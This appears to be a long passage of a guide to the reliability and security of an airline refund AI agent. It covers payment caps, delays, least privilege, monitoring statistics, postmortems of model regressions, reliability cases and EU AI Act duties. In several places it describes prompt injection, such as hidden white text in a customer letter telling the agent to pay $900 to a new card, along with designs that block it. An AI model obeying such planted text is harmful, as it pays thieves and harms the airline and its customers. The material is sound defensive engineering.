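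A check that uses different evidence is usually more useful than another review of the same letter. Pan and colleagues point out that an extra agent with no new information only reprocesses what the others had. For a codeshare ticket, the software could compare the refund with the amount charged to the customer's card.

### Limits on what the agent can do

The program that checks refund amounts already limits each payment, and a daily cap limits the total. If the agent normally pays about 330 refunds a day at an average of $300, a cap of $150,000 leaves room for busy days but still permits a large loss. Caps on narrower categories are tighter. Codeshare refunds might normally come to $1,300 a day, so a $3,000 cap on them would stop a fault in codeshare refunds much sooner.

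A delay can make payments reversible. If the money leaves 24 hours after the agent approves it, staff who discover an outdated fare rule in the afternoon can cancel that day's wrong payments, although honest customers also wait a day longer. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) similarly recommends that agents take only capped and reversible actions. When checks fail, the system it describes takes no action and immediately refers the case to a person with a short explanation.

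To avoid paying a refund twice when it retries, the software creates a unique reference for the refund, saves it before the first attempt, and sends it with every attempt. If the payments tool has already processed the refund with that reference, it returns the original result and sends no more money. Ordinary software must create the reference, because a model might create a new one for each attempt, and the tool could then pay the refund again.

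Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. The refund agent can currently look up any booking. The airline could instead verify the customer and give the agent access to only that customer's booking for a single request. This would stop an attacker from getting someone else's details, and would also stop the agent from opening the wrong booking if it mistypes a reference. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the refund agent could view the sender's booking and request a refund while reading a letter, but it could not approve the refund.

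### Separating customers' text from payments

Two papers from 2025 describe designs that limit prompt injection, the first by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich and the second by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. The general idea is that a system may use information from untrusted text but should never let that text determine which actions it takes.

At the airline, this could work as follows:

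1. Engineers write the sequence of steps for a refund before any letter arrives.
2. A model with no tools reads the letter and fills in a form with a booking reference, a date and a reason from a fixed list.
3. Ordinary software checks the format of each entry and compares it with the airline's records.
4. The same software calculates the maximum refund and sends the payment to the original card.

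Hidden text telling the agent to pay $900 to a new card now has no effect, because the form has no place for an amount or a card number. For an agent with more varied work, a second model could plan the steps from trusted instructions without seeing the letter. The software would track which values came from strangers and refuse to use them in sensitive actions.

The hidden text can still make the reading model enter a false reason, such as "the airline cancelled the flight", so the comparison with the airline's records is essential. The design also makes the agent less flexible, because a customer's unusual problem may not fit the form. Adding a free-text box would bring back some of the risk if another model with access to tools read the text.

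### Where security and reliability controls conflict

Most of these controls limit both accidents and attacks, but each can cause trouble of its own.

| Control | Accident it limits | Attack it limits | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cap | A wrong fare rule | A fraudster's repeated claims | Stops honest refunds after a snowstorm |
| Delayed payment | An error that staff find the same day | A false claim that staff find the same day | Keeps honest customers waiting |
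| Access to one booking at a time | A mistyped reference | Theft of other customers' details | Hides the linked booking needed to settle a claim |
| Second model from another company | Some errors of the first | Some letters written to fool the first | Gives another company customers' letters to protect |
| Automatic switch to the fallback | Failing tools | A flood of forged letters | Lets a vandal shut down the agent |

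Strict security controls can disable the fallback. Suppose the airline suspects a break-in and its security staff revoke the agent's payment credentials. If the fallback program uses the same credentials, it stops too. The airline could give the fallback its own credentials, limited to refunding cancelled flights to the original card, with a low daily cap. This would add another credential that somebody could steal.

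A vandal can also trigger the fallback on purpose. If 50 suspicious letters in an hour switch off the agent, sending 50 letters is enough to divert every customer to the clerks. Blocking individual senders first would make this harder. Retries create a similar problem, because a security filter may treat a legitimate program's repeated attempts as an attack and lock it out.

Blocking an agent's action may also leave it unable to finish its task. *Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a plan, which software checks against the rules before any tool runs. If a rule later blocks a step, the agent uses the plan to find a permitted alternative. Across several benchmarks, the method achieved 1.7 times the average success rate of the best competing methods without breaking any of the specified rules. Some of the apparent conflict between safety and usefulness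 therefore comes from controls that block an action without offering another.

Where a conflict remains, the airline has to compare the harm from acting wrongly with the harm from not acting. A fire exit should unlock when the power fails, even though a burglar could then walk in, but a bank vault should stay locked. Refunds should usually stay locked too, since delaying one by a day does less harm than paying a thief. But a stranded family may need the money for a hotel that night, so clerks should be able to release small payments while the automatic system is locked. Engineers should test this fallback with the agent's credentials revoked, because even if it works in ordinary tests, it may depend on something the lock disables.

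## Monitoring the system in use and correcting failures

Once the refund agent is in service, the airline has to keep measuring how often it is wrong. Payment limits would not stop the agent from paying thousands of customers $60 too little, and somebody has to notice a problem before the airline can switch to the fallback.

### What to watch

| Signal | A change that needs explaining | How it can mislead |
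|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Codeshare tickets rise from 1 to 5 percent of requests | The agent may now handle codeshare tickets well |
| Outputs | The average refund rises by a fifth | Passengers may have bought more expensive tickets |
| Abstentions | The agent refers twice as many requests to clerks | A snowstorm may have produced more hard cases |
| Staff corrections | Clerks overrule fewer refunds | The clerks may have stopped checking carefully |
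| Tool errors | The payments tool times out more often | A tool that returns wrong data may report no error |
| Audited samples | Clerks find more mistakes in a random sample of refunds | Small samples vary by chance |

The audit is the only signal that measures accuracy directly, and it is the most expensive. Checking 200 refunds a week at five minutes each takes a clerk about 17 hours. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and a literature review, lists the lack of correct answers to compare outputs against as a major barrier to monitoring, because those answers often arrive late or cost too much to collect.

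Relying on customers' complaints is cheaper but gives a one-sided picture. A workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy. An airline that relied on complaints would hear from customers it had underpaid but seldom from those it had overpaid.

Automatic scores for the quality of a model's text can also mislead. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tracked GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, over 100-turn conversations. The model's accuracy fell from 61 to 8 percent, while a score for the stability of its answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

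### What a security operations center sees

A security operations center is a team that watches a company's logs for signs of intruders, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or a large transfer of customer data. When the refund agent starts misreading more fare rules, it still uses its own credentials, opens the bookings it should and sends payments of ordinary size. The logs show only authorized actions, so the team has nothing to investigate.

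The engineers who keep the service running may miss the decline too, because they mostly watch for crashes and slow replies. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant told to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes ignores that instruction, but no software error occurs, and weeks pass before anyone recognizes the pattern. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) puts the usual time to detect such changes at one day to several weeks.

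Rao and colleagues separate monitoring whether a system still works from monitoring whether it is secure. This division can leave staff unsure where to report a problem. One participant asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" A security operations center could do both kinds of monitoring, since it already has people on shift and a procedure for alarms, but it would also need a regular supply of audited refunds and someone who knows the fare rules.

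### False alarms and delay

Drift detection compares recent results with a reference period and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. It can raise an alarm when nothing has changed, or detect a real change too late. With the same data, a lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

Suppose the agent gets 2 percent of refunds wrong, and clerks audit a random 200 each week. They will find four errors a week on average, or eight if the error rate doubles to 4 percent. The airline sets its alarm at nine errors in a week.

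If errors are independent, the weekly count follows a binomial distribution. At the old error rate, the chance of nine or more errors is 2.0 percent, so the alarm sounds falsely about one week in 50. At the new rate, the chance is 41 percent, so the alarm fails to sound in most weeks and takes 2.5 weeks on average to detect the doubling.

The weekly alarm wastes information because it starts afresh every Monday. Counts of seven, eight and eight would never trigger it, although 23 errors in three weeks is almost twice the expected 12. A cumulative sum carries the excess forward:

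$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 6)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of errors in week $t$, and 6 is halfway between the four errors expected before the rise and the eight expected after it. In a normal week, the sum falls or stays at zero. If it starts at 0 and the next three weeks have seven, eight and eight errors, it rises to 1, then 3, then 5. The airline can set the alarm at 4 or 5.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch a rise to 4 percent |
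|---|---|---|
| Nine errors in one week | 50 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| Ten errors in one week | 134 weeks | 3.6 weeks |
| Cumulative sum of 4 | 86 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| Cumulative sum of 5 | 189 weeks | 3.1 weeks |

A cumulative sum with an alarm at 5 is better than the ten-error rule on both measures. The improvement is useful but modest, because a sample of 200 refunds gives limited information. The agent handles about 2,300 requests a week, so the rise adds 46 wrong refunds a week, or roughly 140 before the alarm at 5 sounds. To catch the rise much sooner, the airline has to audit more refunds. Auditing 800 a week with an alarm at 25 errors would catch it in about nine weeks out of ten, with about as many false alarms as the nine-error rule, but would take clerks 67 hours a week.

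These figures also hold only if errors are unrelated, so clerks should check whether the errors that triggered an alarm share a cause, such as one cancelled flight, before anyone retrains the model.

### When inputs change but accuracy does not

The airline can monitor inputs without knowing the right answers. If codeshare tickets normally make up 1 percent of its 2,300 weekly requests, it expects about 23 a week, and 40 would be a clear sign of change. But with that many requests, a test can also detect differences that don't matter. A rise in Portuguese letters from 10 to 12 percent would set off a sensitive alarm, even if the agent reads Portuguese as well as English.

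A change in the rules without a change in the inputs is more dangerous. After a fare rule changes, the letters look the same as before, so an input monitor would raise no alarm even if the agent still applied the old rule. An input alarm is therefore a reason to audit more refunds of the kind that has increased, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the agent is still accurate.

A supplier can also change a model it hosts without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a check that repeatedly asks a model for one token and looks for shifts in the probabilities behind it. The researchers monitored 189 commercial connections to models every hour for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they reported a change only when the difference between two adjacent windows of 24 samples was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The check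 costs an estimated 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a method based on a standard benchmark. It can show that a model has changed, but the airline would still have to test whether its refunds have become worse.

### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, explains how three faults in the company's infrastructure made its Claude models worse:

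- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. The fault affected 0.8 percent of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent more requests the wrong way, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour.
- From August 25, a wrong setting made some models produce unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code.
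- In late August, a change to the software that picks each token exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The system sometimes discarded the most probable token.

The third fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem. It removed the workaround the following August because engineers believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding the deeper fault.

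Users began to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests did not show the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, which protected users but made the faults harder to reproduce.

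In the audit example, a fault that affected 0.8 percent of refund requests and caused errors in half of those would raise the agent's error rate from 2 to 2.4 percent. The nine-error alarm would take about 19 weeks on average to sound, so the fault could easily go unnoticed.

Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and promising to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Those plans did not prevent another episode, with different causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23, 2026) traces a month of complaints about its coding tool to three product changes. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. The second was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break, but it kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude lost its record of why it had taken earlier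 steps. The third was an instruction to keep answers short.

The forgetting bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers needed more than a week to find it. The instruction had passed weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests with individual lines of the instructions removed, one test showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic now plans to run broad tests for every change to those instructions and to release risky changes gradually.

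In both episodes, users noticed the decline before the company's tests detected it. But complaints cannot always be traced to one clear cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex team investigated similar complaints about its coding tool and found several smaller problems but no large one that explained a steady decline.

### From a failure report to a tested fix

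Reliability engineers call the repair process a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. For the refund agent, it might work like this:

1. Staff record each failure with its severity, the full input, the agent's actions and the software version. They also record exposure, meaning how many requests that version has handled. Version 12 has misread receipts and paid the wrong amount 18 times in 9,000 requests.
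2. Engineers look for the cause and find that most of the photographs were dark.
3. They add darkened receipts to the training data and produce version 13.
4. They run stored requests through both versions before releasing the new one.
5. They compare failure rates in use. Version 13 has made the same mistake 6 times in 6,000 requests.

The number of failures has fallen by two-thirds, but the rate has only halved, from 2 to 1 per 1,000 requests. Even that drop may be luck, because if the two versions were equally good, 6 or fewer of the 24 failures would still fall under version 13 about 10 percent of the time. After another 6,000 requests at the new rate, the corresponding chance would be below 5 percent. Pan and colleagues recommend also recording changes to tools, memory and source documents, so that engineers can separate the effect of a repair from those of other changes.

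A fix can also seem to work because engineers made it after an unusually bad week. Suppose an audit sets off the alarm by finding nine errors by chance, although the system hasn't got worse. If the engineers then make a useless change, the next audit will still find four errors on average, and they may credit the change with halving the error rate. They should compare the new version with the old one's longer record, including its good weeks.

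For the retest in step 4, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking only at requests that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the old version gets 40 of 2,000 stored requests wrong and the new one gets 55 wrong. If engineers treated these as results from two separate samples, they would expect an increase this large by chance about 6 percent of the time and might dismiss it. But suppose the new version corrected 5 of the old errors and introduced 20 others. If the versions were equally accurate, each of these 25 changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error, and the chance of 20 or more new errors would be only 0.2 percent. The paper reports that its tests can detect drops in accuracy as small as 0.3 percent.

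### Why retraining is not like a security patch

A security patch typically changes a few lines of code to fix a known vulnerability. Retraining a model can introduce new errors while correcting others, because it adjusts parameters that the model uses for many kinds of request.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found regressions between versions of Claude. Opus 4.5 wrapped some results in unrequested data, and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing lists. The experiment was small and manual, but the failures would have affected any program that relied on the old format. They were also easy to miss in an overall score because tests on database and login functions remained stable.

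A security patch can break things too, as Anthropic's removal of its workaround did. Going back to an earlier version is often easier after retraining than after a security patch. An airline that returns to version 12 of its model gets the old mistakes back but knows how often they occur, whereas undoing a security patch reopens a hole that attackers may have read about. The airline should keep the old model, its instructions and its settings together so that it can restore all of them. If the model is hosted, the airline should also confirm that it will remain available.

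A gradual release limits the damage from a bad update but may not reveal it. If version 13 receives 5 percent of the traffic, it handles about 115 requests a week. At an error rate of 4 percent, it would make fewer than five errors a week, which is hard to distinguish from the two or three expected at 2 percent. The stored requests and the paired comparison are better for finding small declines, while the gradual release is useful for catching large ones that the stored requests don't cover.

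### Why incident registries give no failure rates

Public registries such as the AI Incident Database collect reports of failures from many organizations. The expected number of reports about a system is

$$\text{reports} = \text{exposure} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{share of failures reported}$$

A registry normally contains only the number of failures, not the number of requests the system handled. Suppose it lists 30 wrong payments by one company's agent and 10 by another's. If the first agent handled 60 million requests and the second 2 million, the reported rates are 0.5 and 5 per million, ten times higher for the agent with fewer reports. Even this comparison is fair only if both companies' failures are equally likely to reach the registry. Rao and colleagues note that each database has its own criteria and that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which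 favors famous companies and dramatic failures.

The same problem affects trends. If reports double in a year while use triples, failures per request may have fallen by a third, or people may have lost interest in reporting them. Pan and colleagues therefore want field records that link each failure to the system's version, tools and exposure. Companies have reasons to keep such records private, because the records contain customers' data and could lead to lawsuits.

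Registries are still a good source of test cases. The airline could start from Air Canada's bereavement-fare dispute, write 50 test letters in which customers ask for the reduced fare after travelling, and count how many its own agent answers wrongly.

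## Judging the evidence: reliability cases, standards and legal duties

Suppose the refund agent has spent three months drafting refunds for clerks to approve, and the airline now wants to let it pay refunds of up to $500 without a clerk's approval. Someone has to decide whether the airline's test results, attack logs and audit records justify the change. Pan and colleagues recommend writing a reliability case before giving a system more autonomy. This is an argument, supported by evidence, that the system is reliable enough for a stated use.

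### A reliability case for the refund agent

Engineers in other fields write similar documents, often called assurance cases. According to the AI Standards Hub, the international standard ISO/IEC 15026-2 sets minimum requirements for their structure and contents. Pan and colleagues use seven headings, which the airline might fill in like this.

| Heading | The airline's entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
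| Function | Version 14 pays correct refunds of up to $500 and refers everything else | Settings of the payments tool, which refuses larger amounts |
| Envelope | Letters in English, Spanish or Portuguese about individual tickets on the airline's own flights, including letters with forged receipts or hidden instructions | Records of three months of requests |
| Failure definition | A wrong payment, a payment without an identity check, or a referral without a listed ground | The airline's severity classes |
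| Metrics | Wrong payments per 10,000 requests, with a limit of one; false refunds obtained in 300 attempts | Written counting rules |
| Tests | No wrong amounts in 30,000 drafts; one false refund, for $180, in 300 hostile attempts | Clerks' decisions; testers' logs |
| Monitoring | Clerks audit 200 random requests a week | Audit records |
| Limits | No evidence about codeshare tickets or untested fare rules; the case expires if the model, instructions, policy documents or tools change | A list of current versions |

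The test result is slightly weaker than it looks. If clerks catch only 95 percent of wrong amounts, the airline needs about 1,600 more drafts to support its claim.

The monitoring is weaker still. At one wrong payment in 10,000, the audit would find about one a year. If the rate rose to one in 1,000, clerks would take more than five weeks on average to find the first wrong payment, and the agent would have made about a dozen by then. With a limit of $500 per payment, those would cost about $6,000 at most, so the airline might reasonably accept the delay. But the case should list the delay under "limits", where the person approving the agent will see it.

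An agent that updates itself would need a new version number for every change it keeps. Pan and colleagues would treat each update as a repair that needs its own independent tests and a comparison of failure rates before and after.

### Faults that a reviewer should look for

A case can contain only true statements and still fail to support its conclusion. These are some of the ways that could happen at the airline.

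| Fault | How it might appear | What the reviewer should request |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from an older version | Version 13 produced 20,000 of the 30,000 drafts | Results for version 14 alone, or both versions' answers to the same requests |
| Unrepresentative conditions | The three months did not include a major snowstorm | A replay of a very busy day |
| Missing exposure | "Only four complaints since March" | The number of requests, and an audit of refunds that nobody complained about |
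| Failures that occur together | The case multiplies the error rates of the agent and a second model that checks it | A count of requests on which both were wrong |
| Unexplained referrals | The agent referred 4,000 requests, and the case reports its accuracy on the rest | The ground for each referral |
| Mixed severities | One total for misspelled names and wrong payments | A separate count for each class |
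| An unreliable grader | A language model judged whether the refunds were right | A random sample that clerks have graded |

In their reliability case on self-driving tests in California, Pan and colleagues warn against combining events of different severity. They keep collisions separate from disengagements because collisions are rarer and more severe. They also point out that changing the tasks or the grader can change which agent looks best. A reported failure rate therefore depends on how it was measured, and the reviewer needs a record of the method.

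The agent can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Suppose a customer paid $400 for a ticket and the current policy refunds half. The agent misreads the price as $200 and applies an old full-refund rule. It refunds the correct $200, but either mistake alone would cause a wrong refund on another ticket. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer from unsound reasoning as a reasoning failure. Reading the agent's explanation may not reveal the mistakes, since a model can produce a plausible explanation after reaching its answer by another route. Checking the price and the fare rule separately against the airline's records is safer.

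### Whether the format invites confirmation bias

Engineers who have to argue that an agent is reliable tend to look for evidence that it is. A reviewer given a well-organized argument may then check each step without asking what is missing.

Suppose a supplier's agent makes one wrong payment per 10,000 requests on average, so it should fail a test that requires a lower rate. It still has a 5 percent chance of handling 30,000 requests without a wrong payment. If the supplier tests it on five separate batches of 30,000 and reports only the best, the chance that at least one batch is clean is 23 percent.

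But people who want to release an agent have the same bias without a reliability case, and a written argument gives an opponent something specific to attack. A case can also lead to an unwelcome conclusion. Pan and colleagues' California case did not support a claim that Waymo was improving, although they are academics and had less reason than a company selling cars to want a favorable result.

This reply works only if somebody attacks the argument. The airline could require engineers to register every test before running it, which would expose the four unreported batches. It could also give a reviewer from outside the project enough time and money to run new tests. The reviewer should start from the opposite claim, that the agent makes more than one wrong payment in 10,000, and choose the requests most likely to prove it.

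### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Some companies will need evidence of this kind to comply with the law. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include many used in sensitive areas such as education, employment and law enforcement (Annex III). They also include AI in certain products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices and toys (Annex I).

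A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. An agent that only pays refunds would probably not be high-risk, but one that screened the airline's job applicants probably would.

The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, treats accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs.

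| | Paragraph 4: robustness | Paragraph 5: cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | Attempts by unauthorized outsiders to alter the system's use, outputs or performance |
| Required level | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient", with solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks |
| Measures | Technical and organizational, which may include backups | Technical, including defences against poisoned training data and adversarial examples where appropriate |
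| Comparable problem in the refund agent | The codeshare error | White text in an attachment |

Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. If staff investigated only the claims that the agent flagged, they would find only the kinds of fraud it could already detect. Training on those cases would make the agent more likely to flag similar claims but would not help it detect the fraud it missed.

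Nolte and colleagues infer from the Act's wording that the duty on robustness is slightly stricter than the duty on cybersecurity. They suggest that accidental causes are mostly within a provider's control, whereas attackers are not. This reasoning fits a new fare rule better than a snowstorm, which a provider cannot control. Even the stricter duty does not require perfection, because the Act takes account of a system's purpose and the state of the art, and allows some remaining risk.

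The Act requires makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to protect them against attacks, but Nolte and colleagues found no explicit duty to make any general-purpose model robust to noisy or changed data. A company that builds a high-risk system on another company's model therefore cannot assume that the model's maker has made it robust to such data.

### The conflict with the Cybersecurity Act

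Nolte and colleagues criticize the AI Act for artificially separating protection against accidents from protection against attacks, which the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act covers together. The split dates from the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. Before that, the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and a 2020 white paper both treated resistance to attacks as part of robustness. One of the AI Act's introductory recitals still describes technical robustness this way.

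The conflict matters for certification. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. Nolte and colleagues think this implies the broader definition applies, which contradicts the division in Article 15.

Suppose a certificate covers both break-ins and accidental server failures. The part about break-ins helps with paragraph 5. Server failures seem to belong under paragraph 4, but Article 42(2) mentions only cybersecurity, so the provider may have to prove again that its backup works. A certificate that does not cover adversarial examples would not help with those either.

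Nolte and colleagues base their criticism on the text of the law and acknowledge that they had no data on how it works in practice. Limiting a certificate to the requirements it covers should prevent the worst confusion. The more likely problems are duplicated paperwork and managers who mistake a security certificate for evidence of reliability. The split also helps, because a company cannot satisfy paragraph 4 with a security program that addresses only attackers.

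Paragraph 5 is also unusual because it mentions only technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 requires organizational measures too. The EU's data protection law and its NIS 2 Directive on cybersecurity require both technical and organizational measures for security. Nolte and colleagues note that the gap is smaller in practice because companies that use high-risk systems must take organizational measures to follow the provider's instructions.

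### Two European standards at different stages

Article 15 leaves the technical details to standards. A harmonized standard is one that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. A system that complies with one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Authorities who disagree have to prove otherwise, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for separate standards on robustness and cybersecurity.

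The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (draft prEN 18282), is well advanced. It went out for comment on May 7, 2026, and publication is forecast for January 2027. The draft lists measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack. Its testing chapter covers what testers should assume an attacker knows, which events require a new test, and what counts as passing. An annex recommends organizational controls.

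The draft covers only cybersecurity problems specific to AI and leaves conventional IT security to other standards. Nolte and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by imagining the AI model replaced with fixed rules and checking whether the vulnerability disappears. A program that handled refunds by fixed rules could not follow instructions hidden in an attachment as white text, so that vulnerability is specific to AI. A thief with the payment credentials could still empty the account, so credential theft is a conventional security problem.

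Work on the robustness standard has barely started. CEN and CENELEC originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2, but Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, gives that number to a standard on transparency. Robustness is now a separate project, Part 5 of the same series, which began on August 4, 2026. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards institute, lists no draft. DIN still lists prEN 18229-2 under its old title, above a description of the transparency standard, so anyone who orders it for robustness requirements probably won't find them.

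CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced special measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Robustness standards will almost certainly not be ready by then. The first standard to reach the Official Journal was EN 18286:2026, on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Providers with a December 2027 deadline should therefore start collecting their own evidence of robustness. A reliability case is a sensible way to organize that evidence, although it would not create a legal presumption.

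### How NIST and ISO divide the work

NIST's risk management framework also separates reliability from cybersecurity. It puts robustness under the characteristic "valid and reliable" and adversarial inputs under "secure and resilient". In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of a separate profile on AI and cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026) starts test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) with what an organization wants to find out. Pan and colleagues summarize its four stages as setting objectives, designing tests for the particular use, taking measurements and questioning the results. NIST accepted comments until October 6, 2026, so the method may change. Because organizations choose their own objectives, the airline could test blurred and forged receipts in one assessment and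 report the results under both of NIST's characteristics.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is narrower, covering the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, which CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) lists as a European technical report, reviews existing assessment methods. Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Part 3, which DIN lists as a draft, covers statistical methods. The series could help the airline assess its forgery detector, but the AI Act regulates whole systems. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component and then combine the results. Combining them is difficult when components can fail together.

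Automotive standards are similarly divided. ISO/PAS 8800, which builds on ISO 21448, covers safety-related errors in a vehicle's AI components, while ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity.

### Who should own which task

These divisions help organize documents but are a poor guide to assigning work. If the airline followed Article 15 literally, one team would test accidental errors and another would test attacks, and each might build its own copy of the agent. One set of tests can provide evidence for both paragraphs. For example, the program that limits refunds is both a backup against the codeshare error and a defence against white text, and the airline can check the same payment log to see whether it worked in either case.

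The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a better starting point. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code asks providers to assign four responsibilities for systemic risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code does not apply to the airline, but the airline could adapt these responsibilities.

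| Responsibility | Who could hold it | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board | Set the limit on wrong payments and provide the budget |
| Ownership | The head of refunds | Approve the failure definition and envelope, and answer for the agent's losses |
| Support and monitoring: reliability | The reliability engineers | Write the reliability case, count errors, run audits and own the tests against adversarial inputs |
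| Support and monitoring: security | The security team | Protect credentials and servers, and design attacks for the reliability engineers' tests |
| Assurance | Internal auditors | Attack the reliability case and report to the board |

The reliability engineers are a slightly better choice to own the adversarial tests here because they already maintain the test copy and the requests with known answers. The security team could own the tests instead, especially if it has more staff. The reliability case should name the team that owns them.

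The code also requires providers to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. This matters most for the auditors, because if they depend on the project team for test data, they will have trouble finding what the team left out. A small company might have to give one person several of these roles, but no one should review a reliability case they wrote.

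Someone also has to notice when the case expires. Engineers will know when they replace the model, but the fares team could change a refund rule without realizing it affects the agent. The airline's approval process for fare changes could require the head of refunds to confirm, before a new rule takes effect, that the agent has either passed a test on it or will refer the affected tickets.
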